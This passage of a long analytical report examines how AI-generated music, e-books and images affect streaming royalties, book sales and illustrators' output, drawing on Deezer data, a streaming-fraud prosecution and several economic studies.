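|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | We Rave You |
| June 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | We Rave You |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | LexisNexis, The Next Web |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music In Africa |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | We Rave You |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at peak | about 90,000 | Deezer |
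| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | Wendel |

Headlines in July reported that more than half of the songs uploaded to Deezer in June were AI-generated. Deezer's notes give that figure for peak days, so the June average may have been slightly under half. The October figures match June's, so growth may have paused, or Deezer may have reused the June number.

The number of other tracks rises and falls without a trend. AI songs have not replaced them, so there is no sign here that musicians are releasing less. The evidence is rough because the inputs are rounded and the other tracks include partly AI-made songs and perhaps reissues of old recordings. It also can't show whether musicians earn less.

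The upload figures have some support from a competitor. According to The Next Web, Apple Music executives say that more than a third of the tracks uploaded to the service are fully AI-made.

Deezer judged up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. AI tracks received 1% to 3% of all plays, so if 85% of those were fraudulent, people's listening to AI tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. The share is higher if fraud usually ran below 85%.

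Most fake plays on Deezer went to tracks that were not fully AI-made. Fake plays of fully AI-made tracks made up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all plays, which is between a tenth and a third of the 8% that Deezer judged fraudulent.

The 85% is a share of plays, so it doesn't show that 85% of AI songs were uploaded for fraud, though Deezer concludes that fraud is the main purpose of uploading them. A birthday song played to ten friends counts as one upload, and so does a song that bots played 3,000 times. A small group of fraudsters could therefore produce most of the plays while hobbyists produced many of the songs.

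As with Google's results, it is a little unfair to compare AI's share of uploads (half) with its share of plays (1% to 3%), because people play songs of every age. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) puts Deezer's catalogue at 120 million songs. The 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer tagged in 2025 would be about 11% of that (Paste's figure of 1% is a mistake). AI tracks' share of plays is still far below their share of the catalogue, but the same is true of most new songs by unknown musicians.

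### How bots take money from a shared pool

Most large services pay musicians from a shared pool. Spotify, Apple Music and several others give each artist a share of the royalties equal to the artist's share of all plays, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. Amazon also pays authors of subscription e-books from a shared pool.

Suppose a service pays out $1 million for 100 million plays, or 1 cent per play. If 2 million of those plays are of AI tracks and bots make 85% of those 2 million, the 1.7 million fake plays take $17,000 from the pool. If the service detects and excludes them, it can divide the same $1 million among the 98.3 million real plays, at about 1.017 cents each. A musician with a million plays would then earn $10,173 rather than $10,000. The loss to each musician is small, which helps explain why few notice it.

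Uploading AI tracks doesn't by itself lower anyone's pay, because a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool, but real plays do lower it. In the example, people play AI songs 300,000 times, and the owners of those songs collect about $3,000 that no fraud filter would return, because the plays are real. It hardly matters whether the listeners would otherwise have played a human song. Subscribers pay the same fee however long they listen, so extra plays dilute the pool without adding money to it. Several artists' groups made this complaint in February 2026 in an open letter, "Say No To Suno", writing that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists".

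Some estimates of the total loss use AI's share of uploads, but royalties depend on plays. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) reports an estimate by Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp tracks streaming fraud. He values each percentage point of the market at a couple of hundred million dollars a year and puts the loss at a billion or more. The article bases this on Deezer's estimate that 18% of uploads were AI-made. If every service had Deezer's proportions and filtered out nothing, fake plays of AI songs would take about $170 million to $510 million a year. Deezer also cites a projection by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Deezer took part in that study, and its own play figures are still far below that level.

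### The case of Michael Smith

Streaming fraudsters need many songs more than good ones. The best-documented example is Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes his methods. In October 2017, Smith emailed himself a plan. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners that could each play about 636 songs a day. That made 661,440 plays a day, which would have brought in $1.2 million a year at half a cent per play.

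Smith's own catalogue was too small for the plan. "I can't run the bots without content," he wrote to a partner in 2019. If the bots had spread their plays over 100 songs, each song would have had more than 6,600 plays a day and the services would have noticed, whereas 100,000 songs would bring that down to fewer than seven each.

From 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied Smith with thousands of songs a week and called them "instant music". Smith gave the tracks random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to invented artists such as "Calm Baseball". In February 2024 he boasted of 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about a third of a cent per play. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million bot plays in one month of 2023, about four times the rate he originally planned.

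Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026 and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The maximum was five years. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four, but music companies welcomed the sentence as a deterrent, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026).

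The scheme began years before Suno or Udio existed, so it did not depend on songs that anyone would enjoy. With today's generators, anyone can get the same supply of songs without a partner who runs an AI company.

### What Deezer does about AI songs

To limit fraud, Deezer pays nothing for plays it judges fake and reduces the royalties from any user who passes 1,000 plays. Each of Smith's bots would have reached that limit on its second day. To limit listening to AI music, Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and since June 2025 it has labelled albums of AI music.

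In July 2026 the company said it would delete AI tracks that fraudsters use and any that nobody has played for six months. In October it promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that will let users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results.

By August 2026 Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from recommendations, roughly ten million more than its daily upload figures add up to. The company does not explain the difference, but an improved detector may have found AI songs among older uploads.

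Many listeners find unfamiliar music through recommendations and ready-made playlists. Deezer excludes AI songs from both, so people can reach them mainly through search, a link, or a playlist that someone made by hand. Deezer says AI songs' share of plays is low "because" of this exclusion. The 1% to 3% share is therefore partly a result of Deezer's policy, and it doesn't show that listeners would ignore AI music on a service that recommended it.

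It is unclear how much of the low figure comes from the policy. Deezer's detector and its exclusion rule arrived at about the same time, so there is no earlier period to compare. Deezer also has an interest in crediting the policy, because it presents its controls as a reason to use the service. Most AI tracks come from unknown acts and might have found few listeners even without the policy.

The deletion rule adds to the effect. An AI song that Deezer doesn't recommend is less likely to get the one play that would prevent its deletion, and the six-month limit applies only to AI tracks.

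### Spotify, and the acts that found listeners

Spotify, the largest subscription music service, sorts tracks mainly by quality and conduct. According to Tubefilter, an executive told reporters that the company tags slop, spam and low-effort tracks, removes them from recommendations and deletes only "egregious spam". In October 2026 Spotify announced that it had removed more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks from recommendations in a year, McNeal (2026) reported in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*. Holt (2026) pointed out in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that the company had not necessarily deleted them.

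Spotify also says it has deleted more than 75 million spam tracks. It had already given that figure in 2025 for the previous 12 months, so the number may not be new. Neither total is comparable with Deezer's 42 million, because Spotify counts duplicates and artificially short tracks as spam, and people can upload those without AI.

In August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles whose public identity appears to be an AI-generated person. By default, Spotify leaves these acts out of recommendations, except for users who follow such acts. The badge depends on the artist's identity, not on how the music was made. A real singer who generates every song with Suno can avoid the badge, while someone who records real instruments under an AI-generated persona may get it. Deezer's rule would treat these two artists the opposite way.

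Among other services, Bandcamp has banned AI music, Tidal has stopped paying for it, and Apple Music and Amazon mostly rely on AI labels. Like YouTube, Spotify is restricting some AI content while selling other kinds. It is preparing a paid tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists who agree to take part.

Some AI acts have found an audience. In 2025, plays of the Velvet Sundown, a band that did not exist, rose sharply while its creators circulated AI-generated photos of the members. Fortune credits the episode with starting a debate about transparency. Breaking Rust and Xania Monet, both openly AI projects, reached the Billboard charts. Some of those charts require far fewer listeners than Billboard's main one, so a placing alone is weak evidence of a large audience. But a record company valued Monet's audience enough to sign a multimillion-dollar deal.

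Monet also makes it harder to call all such music slop. The name belongs to an AI-generated avatar, but Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet, writes the words and uses Suno to set them to R&B. Unlike Smith's "instant music," these songs have words chosen by someone with something to say. Deezer's detector would presumably still flag the recordings, and Spotify's badge would probably apply to the avatar.

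### What listeners want and what they have

For Deezer's second survey on AI music, published in November 2026, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-made and AI-assisted music, and 69% thought fully AI-made music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Of the 6,672 who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-made music.

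Far fewer streaming users, 41%, would like to filter out AI-generated music, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. While 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with AI and little human involvement, 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. In Brazil, 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries.

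Luminate, an entertainment analytics company with no streaming service of its own, also found discomfort with AI music. Net interest, the share of people comfortable with it minus the share uncomfortable, fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. About a third were indifferent.

Listeners may not be able to act on these views, because they may not recognize AI songs by ear. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of respondents failed a test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant identifying all three, random guessing would succeed one time in eight, more often than the 3% who passed. Many people probably mistook the AI songs for human ones.

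The finding that drew the most attention in 2026 combines figures from two different groups. In Ipsos's sample, 74% of streaming users didn't think they had fully AI-made music in their playlists. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-made track in a playlist, according to Deezer's records.

People who transfer their playlists to a new service are unlikely to be typical users. They may have larger collections. Some may have switched because their old service kept recommending AI songs, while others who dislike AI music may have always avoided it, so the bias could go in either direction.

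Having at least one AI-made song is also a low threshold. If just 1 song in every 1,000 were AI-made, 57% of people with 850 songs in their playlists would have at least one. Deezer's detector could also add a few people to the count by mistake. At its stated limit of one false alarm in 10,000, up to 8% of people with 850 human-made songs would have at least one wrongly flagged.

Deezer also benefits from the comparison. It commissioned the survey, has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and competes with the services these people left. Its July announcement ends with instructions for moving a music library from a rival.

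The gap is probably still real. If both percentages applied to the same people, at least 31% of them would have an AI track in their playlists without thinking they do.

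## Self-published books on Amazon

Deezer's figures don't show whether AI songs cost other musicians money or whether they benefit listeners. Researchers have begun to measure both effects for books, mostly on Amazon, which sells about two-thirds of the world's e-books.

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing service lets anyone publish a book at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Authors must tell Amazon if they used AI to generate the text, but Amazon doesn't tell shoppers. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, and tries to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows. Some of his books have never sold a copy.

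*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. It also mentions *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that the publisher Hachette cancelled in 2026 after an independent analysis found it to be largely AI-generated. Individual cases can't show what has happened to the market as a whole, so Chakrabarty's group followed the sales of thousands of genre novels. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel had already studied e-books of every kind, mainly to find out whether readers gain from the new titles.

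### Counting the books and their readers

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted the English-language e-books that appeared on Amazon each month from 2020 to 2025. The total stayed at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Growth varied widely by subject. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, but only 1.3 times as many new literature and fiction books.

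They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged almost nothing from 2020 to 2022, but by 2025 the monthly share of new books with AI text had passed 60%. The growth in releases supports these figures, since counting every release above the 2022 level as an AI book gives a similar AI share. The number of human-written books stayed between about 1.2 million and 1.5 million a year from 2022 to 2025.

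Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for each book, so Reimers and Waldfogel counted how many people had rated each one. They call this measure "quality", meaning whatever makes people buy a book. It doesn't measure depth, so a forgettable thriller with 5,000 ratings counts as better than a fine novel with 50. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), uses "usage" in its title, which is the better word.

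Older books have had more time to collect ratings. To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded each book's ratings on 6 February and again on 5 April 2026, calculated how fast books of each age gained ratings, and used those rates to project each book's total at age six. For example, if books typically double their ratings between their first and sixth birthdays, a one-year-old book with 50 ratings counts as having 100. A book with no ratings gets a small expected number, based on how often unrated books of its age receive their first ratings.

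The correlation between ratings and estimated sales of earlier e-books was almost 0.4 a month after publication and reached 0.6 after about seven months. Ratings are thus a fair guide to sales for older books but a rough one for the newest, which include the most AI books. AI books also did worse on Amazon's sales ranks, which don't depend on readers leaving ratings.

AI books were expected to have about 61% fewer ratings after six years than human-written books of the same category and month. Their average rating was also 0.2 stars lower. Much of the difference comes from who uses AI. In a separate sample of eight narrow subjects, AI appeared in more than 40% of the 2023–2025 books by newcomers but in about 10% of those by authors who had published before 2023. Among the established authors, those whose earlier books had sold poorly used AI more.

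Reimers and Waldfogel could therefore compare AI books with other books by the same author. In that sample, the AI books of 2025 had 78% fewer expected ratings than human-written books in general, but only 29% fewer than their authors' other books. Both gaps were wider in 2023, at 89% and 35%. An author's experience with AI didn't explain the improvement, which suggests that the models got better.

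In the eight subjects, established authors, those who had started between 2010 and 2022, released more books from 2024 on than before the AI boom. The latest revision adds that their output of books without AI stayed stable. This is good evidence against one form of crowding out, in which human-written books stop appearing, but it doesn't show what those books earned.

### Why more bad books can mean more good ones

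Reimers and Waldfogel compare publishing to "draws from the urn" to explain how readers could gain from a flood of worse books. Nobody knows in advance which book will appeal to readers, so more attempts bring more successes, even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

Suppose 1,000 books appear in a month and their appeal follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 100th best book is at the cutoff for the top 10%, so it scores about 1.28. Now suppose AI raises the number of books to 5,000 and lowers the mean to −0.5. The 100th best is now at the cutoff for the top 2%, which is 2.05 standard deviations above the new mean, so it scores 1.55. The table repeats the calculation for other ranks and for a larger fall in the mean.

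| Book's rank in the month | 1,000 books, mean 0 | 5,000 books, mean −0.5 | 5,000 books, mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.38 | 1.88 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.05 |
| 500th best | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

With a mean of −0.5, the typical book is much worse, but the 100th and 500th best are better than before, and the 10th best barely changes. With a mean of −1, the 10th and 100th best are both worse, because the extra books no longer make up for each book's lower odds of being good.

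That last case can only arise if the original books change too. If AI adds 4,000 titles and the same 1,000 human-written books still appear, the book at each rank is at least as good as before, because an added book can displace only worse ones. The important question is then how many of the added books are good, which depends on the spread of their quality as well as the mean. If the 4,000 have a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 1, about 150 of them beat the old 100th best. If their spread is only 0.5, fewer than one does.

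The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise this doubt in *The Economics of Book Slop*, a Justified Posteriors podcast episode about the paper. They suspect that AI makes it easier to write a good-enough book but also makes books more alike, so great ones remain as rare as before.

Among the 200 most popular new books in each category each month, the rise in releases brought no clear improvement. Beyond about 600th place, a 10% rise in a category's releases went with roughly 12% more expected ratings for the book at a given rank. Books this far down the list sell few copies. In the first version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 100th-ranked book of a month sells a median of 686 copies in five years, and the 1,000th-ranked book 57.

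### What readers gained

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for goods and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $8 for a mystery and got it for $3 has a surplus of $5. To estimate how much AI books add to consumer surplus, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit, a standard economic model of how people choose among many products. They calculated the surplus from all of a year's new e-books, then removed the AI books and calculated it again.

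The full formula adds up every book. When each title has a tiny share of the market, it reduces almost exactly to

gain = 1 / (1 − *a*)^(1 − *σ*) − 1

Here *a* is the share of readership that goes to AI books, and *σ* measures, from 0 to 1, how willing readers are to swap one book for another. If *σ* were 1, any book would do as well as any other and extra titles would be worth nothing. Reimers and Waldfogel set *σ* at 0.443, from their earlier work. The shares in the table follow from that value and the gains they published.

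| Year | New e-books | AI share of titles | AI share of readership (calculated) | Gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 6% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 12% | 7.2% |

In 2025, AI books made up 53% of supply and received about 12% of attention. If they had attracted as many readers per title as human books, the gain would have been about 52% instead of 7.2%. The 7.2% figure also depends on *σ*, and would be 3.2% if *σ* were 0.75 and 9.8% if it were 0.25.

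In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel gave a much larger estimate, that AI could in the long run raise the surplus by "a quarter to a half". They had not yet used an AI detector, so they compared all the books of 2020–2022 with all the books of 2023–2025. The later books were of lower quality, which would have cut the surplus by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same. Because the number rose from 3.6 million to 6.7 million, the surplus instead rose by 21%. The estimate of "a quarter to a half" came from simulated markets with two and three times the earlier number of books, picked at random from the 2023–2025 releases, where the surplus rose by 24% and 53%.

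The simulations multiplied human-written books along with AI ones. By the detector's results, about 60% of the 2023–2025 releases were human-written. A tripled market with the same mix would contain about 6.4 million human-written books, but only about 4 million appeared in those years. The 53% figure is also based on the assumption that the peak rate of late 2025 is permanent.

The May revision avoids both problems because it counts only the books that appeared and attributes to AI only those in which the detector found AI text. The estimate also changed between versions. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the economic research bureau that issued the paper, puts the gain at 5% for the actual releases and 10% for the tripled market. The latest abstract describes the gain as only modest and gives no number.

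The 7% gain is a percentage of the surplus from one year's new books. Most readers can also choose older books, so the gain relative to everything they could read is smaller. The calculation also leaves out the effort of finding a good book. It assumes that readers can skip bad books effortlessly, so an extra title never reduces the surplus. The economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist accepts a modest gain if that assumption holds. Star ratings help readers avoid bad books, but only after somebody has read those books.

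The same model implies a loss for human authors. About 12 of every 100 readings of new e-books in 2025 were of AI books. Without those books, the model predicts that about five of the 12 readings would have gone to human-written books and the other seven would not have happened, so human-written books would have had about 6% more readings. The 6% figure depends on a value of *σ* that nobody has measured for AI books, but the example shows that readers can gain while human authors lose.

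### Sales of genre fiction

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for such a loss directly in a random sample of self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales records that cover about 95% of e-book sales on Amazon. They left out books that had never reached Amazon's top 1.5 million, since those hardly sell, which left 14,419 titles.

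They also ran the full text of every book through a newer version of the Pangram detector, which splits each chapter into passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that the detector doesn't label as human-written. A single flagged passage moves a book out of the "no AI text" group, so the group with light AI text may include some novels that people wrote without AI.

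| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Light (up to 25%) | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Substantial (over 25%) | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with more than half AI text made up 15% of titles and 7.9% of sales, counting each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On average, a book with no AI text sold nearly twice as many copies as one with substantial AI text. Books that used AI more heavily tended to sell worse.

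However, the AI books' share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. The most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 sales, before Amazon took its cut, and eight books under one author's name together earned $1.7 million.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the sampled books within each genre every week and found that AI books took a growing share of the top 25 places. Because the ranking includes only the sampled books, these places are easier to reach than places on Amazon's own bestseller lists.

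Of the 824 authors whose output the group followed, only 311 published faster than before. Of the 385 who published more books with substantial AI text after their first such book, 287 raised their monthly output. The rise in output came from authors who kept using AI, and the top quarter of those 385 wrote about 60% of the later AI books by all 385.

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, but these figures exaggerate it. The records begin with books from January 2023, so every title was new in the first quarter, while most were past their best months for sales by the last.

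Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and 20 in every quarter after that. In the first quarter, 100 books sell 10,000 copies. In the 13th, 1,300 books sell 34,000. The number of books being sold has grown 13-fold and total sales only 3.4-fold, although each new book has sold as well as earlier ones did at the same age.

The group's comparison of books of the same age is better evidence. They measured revenue per book for each year's releases, from pre-orders through the 90th day on sale, counting only books that sold at least one copy. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text it fell in seven, so the fall can't be due only to weak AI books lowering the average. In the eighth genre, fantasy and horror, which AI books had reached last and to the smallest extent, books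 with no AI text earned 35% more.

The decline wasn't steady, though. Revenue per book rose in 2024, both for books with AI text and for books without it, while AI books were already multiplying. If dilution lowered revenue per book that year, something else more than offset it.

### The Kindle Unlimited comparison

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription library, costs about $12 a month and included roughly half of the e-books that Reimers and Waldfogel sampled. It pays authors from a shared pool, as music services do. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, so one might expect AI books to do better there than in the ordinary shop.

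Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked genres by how many of their titles were in Kindle Unlimited, then compared the top and bottom groups, leaving out the middle. In both groups, books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with substantial AI text. After adjusting for the month and for how common AI books were, that lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with the most Kindle Unlimited titles, and the lead in revenue was 8.4 points smaller.

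Chakrabarty and colleagues think this happens because subscribers choose their next book from one shared collection, so each AI title competes for the same borrowings. That is plausible, but the comparison leaves out the middle of the eight genres, so only a few remain on each side, and those differ in other ways. Romance readers, for example, may read more books and care less about who wrote them. The sales records also don't separate borrowed copies from bought ones. The group calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, which isn't what authors earn from borrowed books. The researchers don't claim that Kindle Unlimited causes the difference.

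### Phrases found in few other books

Chakrabarty and colleagues examined wording to find what sets the successful AI books apart from the rest. They listed every sequence of five or more words in the top-earning books and called a sequence rare if it appeared in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a collection of web text 4.7 trillion tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). "The question circled his mind like a vulture" contains a rare sequence. They then measured how much of each book consisted of rare sequences.

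Rare phrases covered 41.6% of the words in the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, and 37.2% in the 200 top earners with no AI text. They covered only 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The AI and human bestsellers therefore differ much less from each other than either group does from the prize books. Most of the overlap seems to be typical of genre fiction, whether a person or an AI writes it.

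Among the AI bestsellers, coverage was also 7.6 points higher for every tenfold rise in revenue. There was no clear link among the human-written bestsellers, but the evidence that the two groups differ in this respect is borderline (p = 0.063; the usual cutoff is 0.05). The comparison includes only bestsellers, so it can't show whether AI books that failed used fewer such phrases.

Ai2, whose search tool the group used, explains in *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) that a match doesn't prove where a phrase came from or who wrote it. Chakrabarty goes further there, arguing that a phrase found in very few books and nowhere on the web was probably taken from books. But the group did not check whether people had written the matching books, so some of the overlap may be AI books resembling one another.

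### Why the two studies disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that about 40% of the e-books of 2023–2025 contain AI text. They included every subject and every title, even those that nobody bought, and counted a book as AI if the detector flagged any of its 1,000-word preview. A novel with a human-written opening would therefore count as human even if the rest was generated. Chakrabarty and colleagues analyzed whole books, but only self-published genre fiction that had sold at least a little. They found some AI text in 37% of these books and a substantial amount in 20%. The samples differ so much that the similarity between 40% and 37% is largely coincidence.

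Their findings on human-written books are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readership of these books held steady, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue fell for novels with no AI text. One reason may be how they averaged. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of each book's ratings, which mostly reflects the typical book. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a plain average of revenue per book, which bestsellers dominate.

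If nine books sell 10 copies each and a tenth sells 10,000, halving the bestseller's sales lowers the plain average by about half, from 1,009 to 509, but lowers the average based on logarithms by only 7%. A market in which successful genre authors lose sales while most others sell as much as before could produce both results. Prices may also matter, since a book can keep its readers and still earn less.

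Self-selection is a less likely explanation. Authors who took up AI left the group with no AI text, so if they had been the more successful ones, the group's average would have fallen even without any harm from competition. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to use AI, and their departure should have raised the average.

Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that lower prices and greater variety may benefit readers. They are concerned with the effect on authors and with copyright law, where harm to the market for the original works counts against a company that copied them without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Facebook's owner for training AI on their books. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in 2025 but suggested that "market dilution" by large numbers of competing AI books could decide such cases if authors had evidence of it. The sales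 study offers some evidence of falling revenue, but it doesn't show how much of the AI books' success depends on training with copyrighted books.

Neither study isolates the effect of AI on human authors' income. The sales records start in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Self-published novels may already have been earning less each year as more writers joined the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues doubt that a general decline explains their results, because fantasy and horror moved the other way. But a surge in demand for fantasy would produce the same pattern, and with only eight genres, one unusual genre can strongly affect the result. A stronger test would use sales records from several years before 2023 and follow the same authors through the arrival of AI books, comparing authors in genres that filled up quickly with authors in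 genres that did not.

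## Illustrators and image sellers after image generators

Unlike the studies of books, two studies of pictures compare creators who face heavy competition from AI with similar creators who face little. They cover Pixiv, a Japanese site where people post anime and manga-style drawings, and a large site that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures used to illustrate articles and adverts.

### How the Pixiv comparison works

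On 3 October 2022 NovelAI, an American subscription service for writing with AI, added an image generator that was unusually good at anime-style pictures and cost as little as $10 a month. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with only 4% of comics. A comic character has to keep the same hair and clothes from panel to panel, and the generator changed such details each time it ran, even with an identical prompt.

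Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this gap to estimate how the generator affected artists already on the site. Their difference-in-differences method uses the change in comic artists' uploads to estimate how illustrators' uploads would have changed without the generator. A before-and-after count of illustrators' uploads would be misleading, because uploads also vary with the seasons and the popularity of particular series.

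Suppose a group of illustrators posted 200 pictures a month before the generator's launch and 171 after it, a fall of 14.5%. Over the same period, a group of comic artists went from 100 posts to 95, a 5% fall caused by something unrelated to the generator. If that also lowered the illustrators' output by 5%, they would have posted 190 pictures without the generator. They posted 171, so the generator's estimated effect is a 10% fall.

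Kim and colleagues did this for about 735,000 artists at once, with the model

expected uploads = exp(*β* × *I* × *A* + *artist* + *series and month*)

Here *I* is 1 for illustrators and 0 for comic artists, and *A* is 1 from October 2022 and 0 before. The *artist* term accounts for some people always posting more than others. The last term accounts for a surge of interest in, say, Naruto in a particular month. The estimate of *β* was −0.107, and exp(−0.107) is 0.899, so illustrators posted 10.1% less than they otherwise would have.

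The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same proportion without the generator. Nobody can check this for the months after the launch, but the gap between the groups had been steady for the eight months before it. AI also affected comic artists to some extent. The true effect on illustrators is larger than 10.1% if AI pictures discouraged some comic artists, and smaller if viewers turned from illustrations to comics and encouraged comic artists to post more.

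### What happened to the illustrators

Fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's existing artists switched to posting mostly AI pictures. Newcomers made about 90% of the AI content, and those who posted mostly AI illustrations averaged 15 uploads a month, compared with 1.6 for existing illustrators. The fall in uploads was therefore mostly among people who did not post AI work, though some of them may have used AI for sketches, which Pixiv's labels would not show.

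Illustrators in the top 1% by number of posts, who had uploaded more than 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. Most others in the upper half cut theirs by 7% to 10%, and the less active half posted about 7% more. The average still fell by 10.1% because it counts pictures, and the active half post most of them. Earlier studies that followed only successful or professional creators found falls of 21% to 38%, which probably overstate the effect on a typical artist.

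Kim and colleagues also report that uploads fell more among commercial illustrators, whose posts mostly link to places where they sell subscriptions or books, than among other illustrators (14.3% versus 9.4%). But the 14.3% is measured against commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12% relative to other comic artists. Measured against non-commercial comic artists, commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4%, a smaller fall than that of other illustrators.

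The 14.3% estimate is right only if commercial illustrators would otherwise have shared the comic artists' rise in posting, and they might not have. Comic Market, Japan's largest fair for self-published comics, held its first summer event since the pandemic in August 2022, and Kim and colleagues think that comic artists posted more beforehand to advertise. If later fairs had the same effect, part of the 14.3% was not caused by AI.

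Illustrations also lost attention after the launch. New bookmarks, which Pixiv users add to save pictures to a personal collection, fell by 28.5% to 32.4% per illustration relative to comics. This estimate is less certain than the one for uploads, because bookmarks for illustrations and comics had already diverged in August 2022. Bookmarks matter to income because artists sell subscriptions to people who already like their work. Viewers also bookmarked AI pictures, and those by established artists drew 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

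The best evidence that AI pictures caused these losses comes from comparing fan art of different series. Genshin Impact, a video game, attracted the most AI pictures relative to its earlier output, while the manga Jujutsu Kaisen attracted almost none. Kim and colleagues estimate that a series that gained one AI picture for every two illustrations people used to post had about 7% fewer uploads by existing illustrators and 45% fewer bookmarks per picture than a series that gained none. The link is strong for bookmarks but borderline for uploads (p = 0.075). General gloom about AI can't easily explain the pattern, because it would have affected artists in every series.

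Some artists appear to have moved to other subjects. After the launch, illustrators used their usual tags (labels such as "black hair") less if those tags had become the most common on AI pictures. Those working in the most affected series also added other series, but only one extra series a month for every 17 artists.

Some of this would have happened without AI. Kim and colleagues chose these groups by what they had posted before the launch, and people at the extreme of any measure tend to move back towards the average. An artist can also drop a tag without changing the drawing, and the researchers did not have the images to check.

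### A stock-image site opens to AI

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a site with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images, every image costs the same, and the seller gets 33% of the price. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still refused AI images showing real brands, to avoid copyright trouble.

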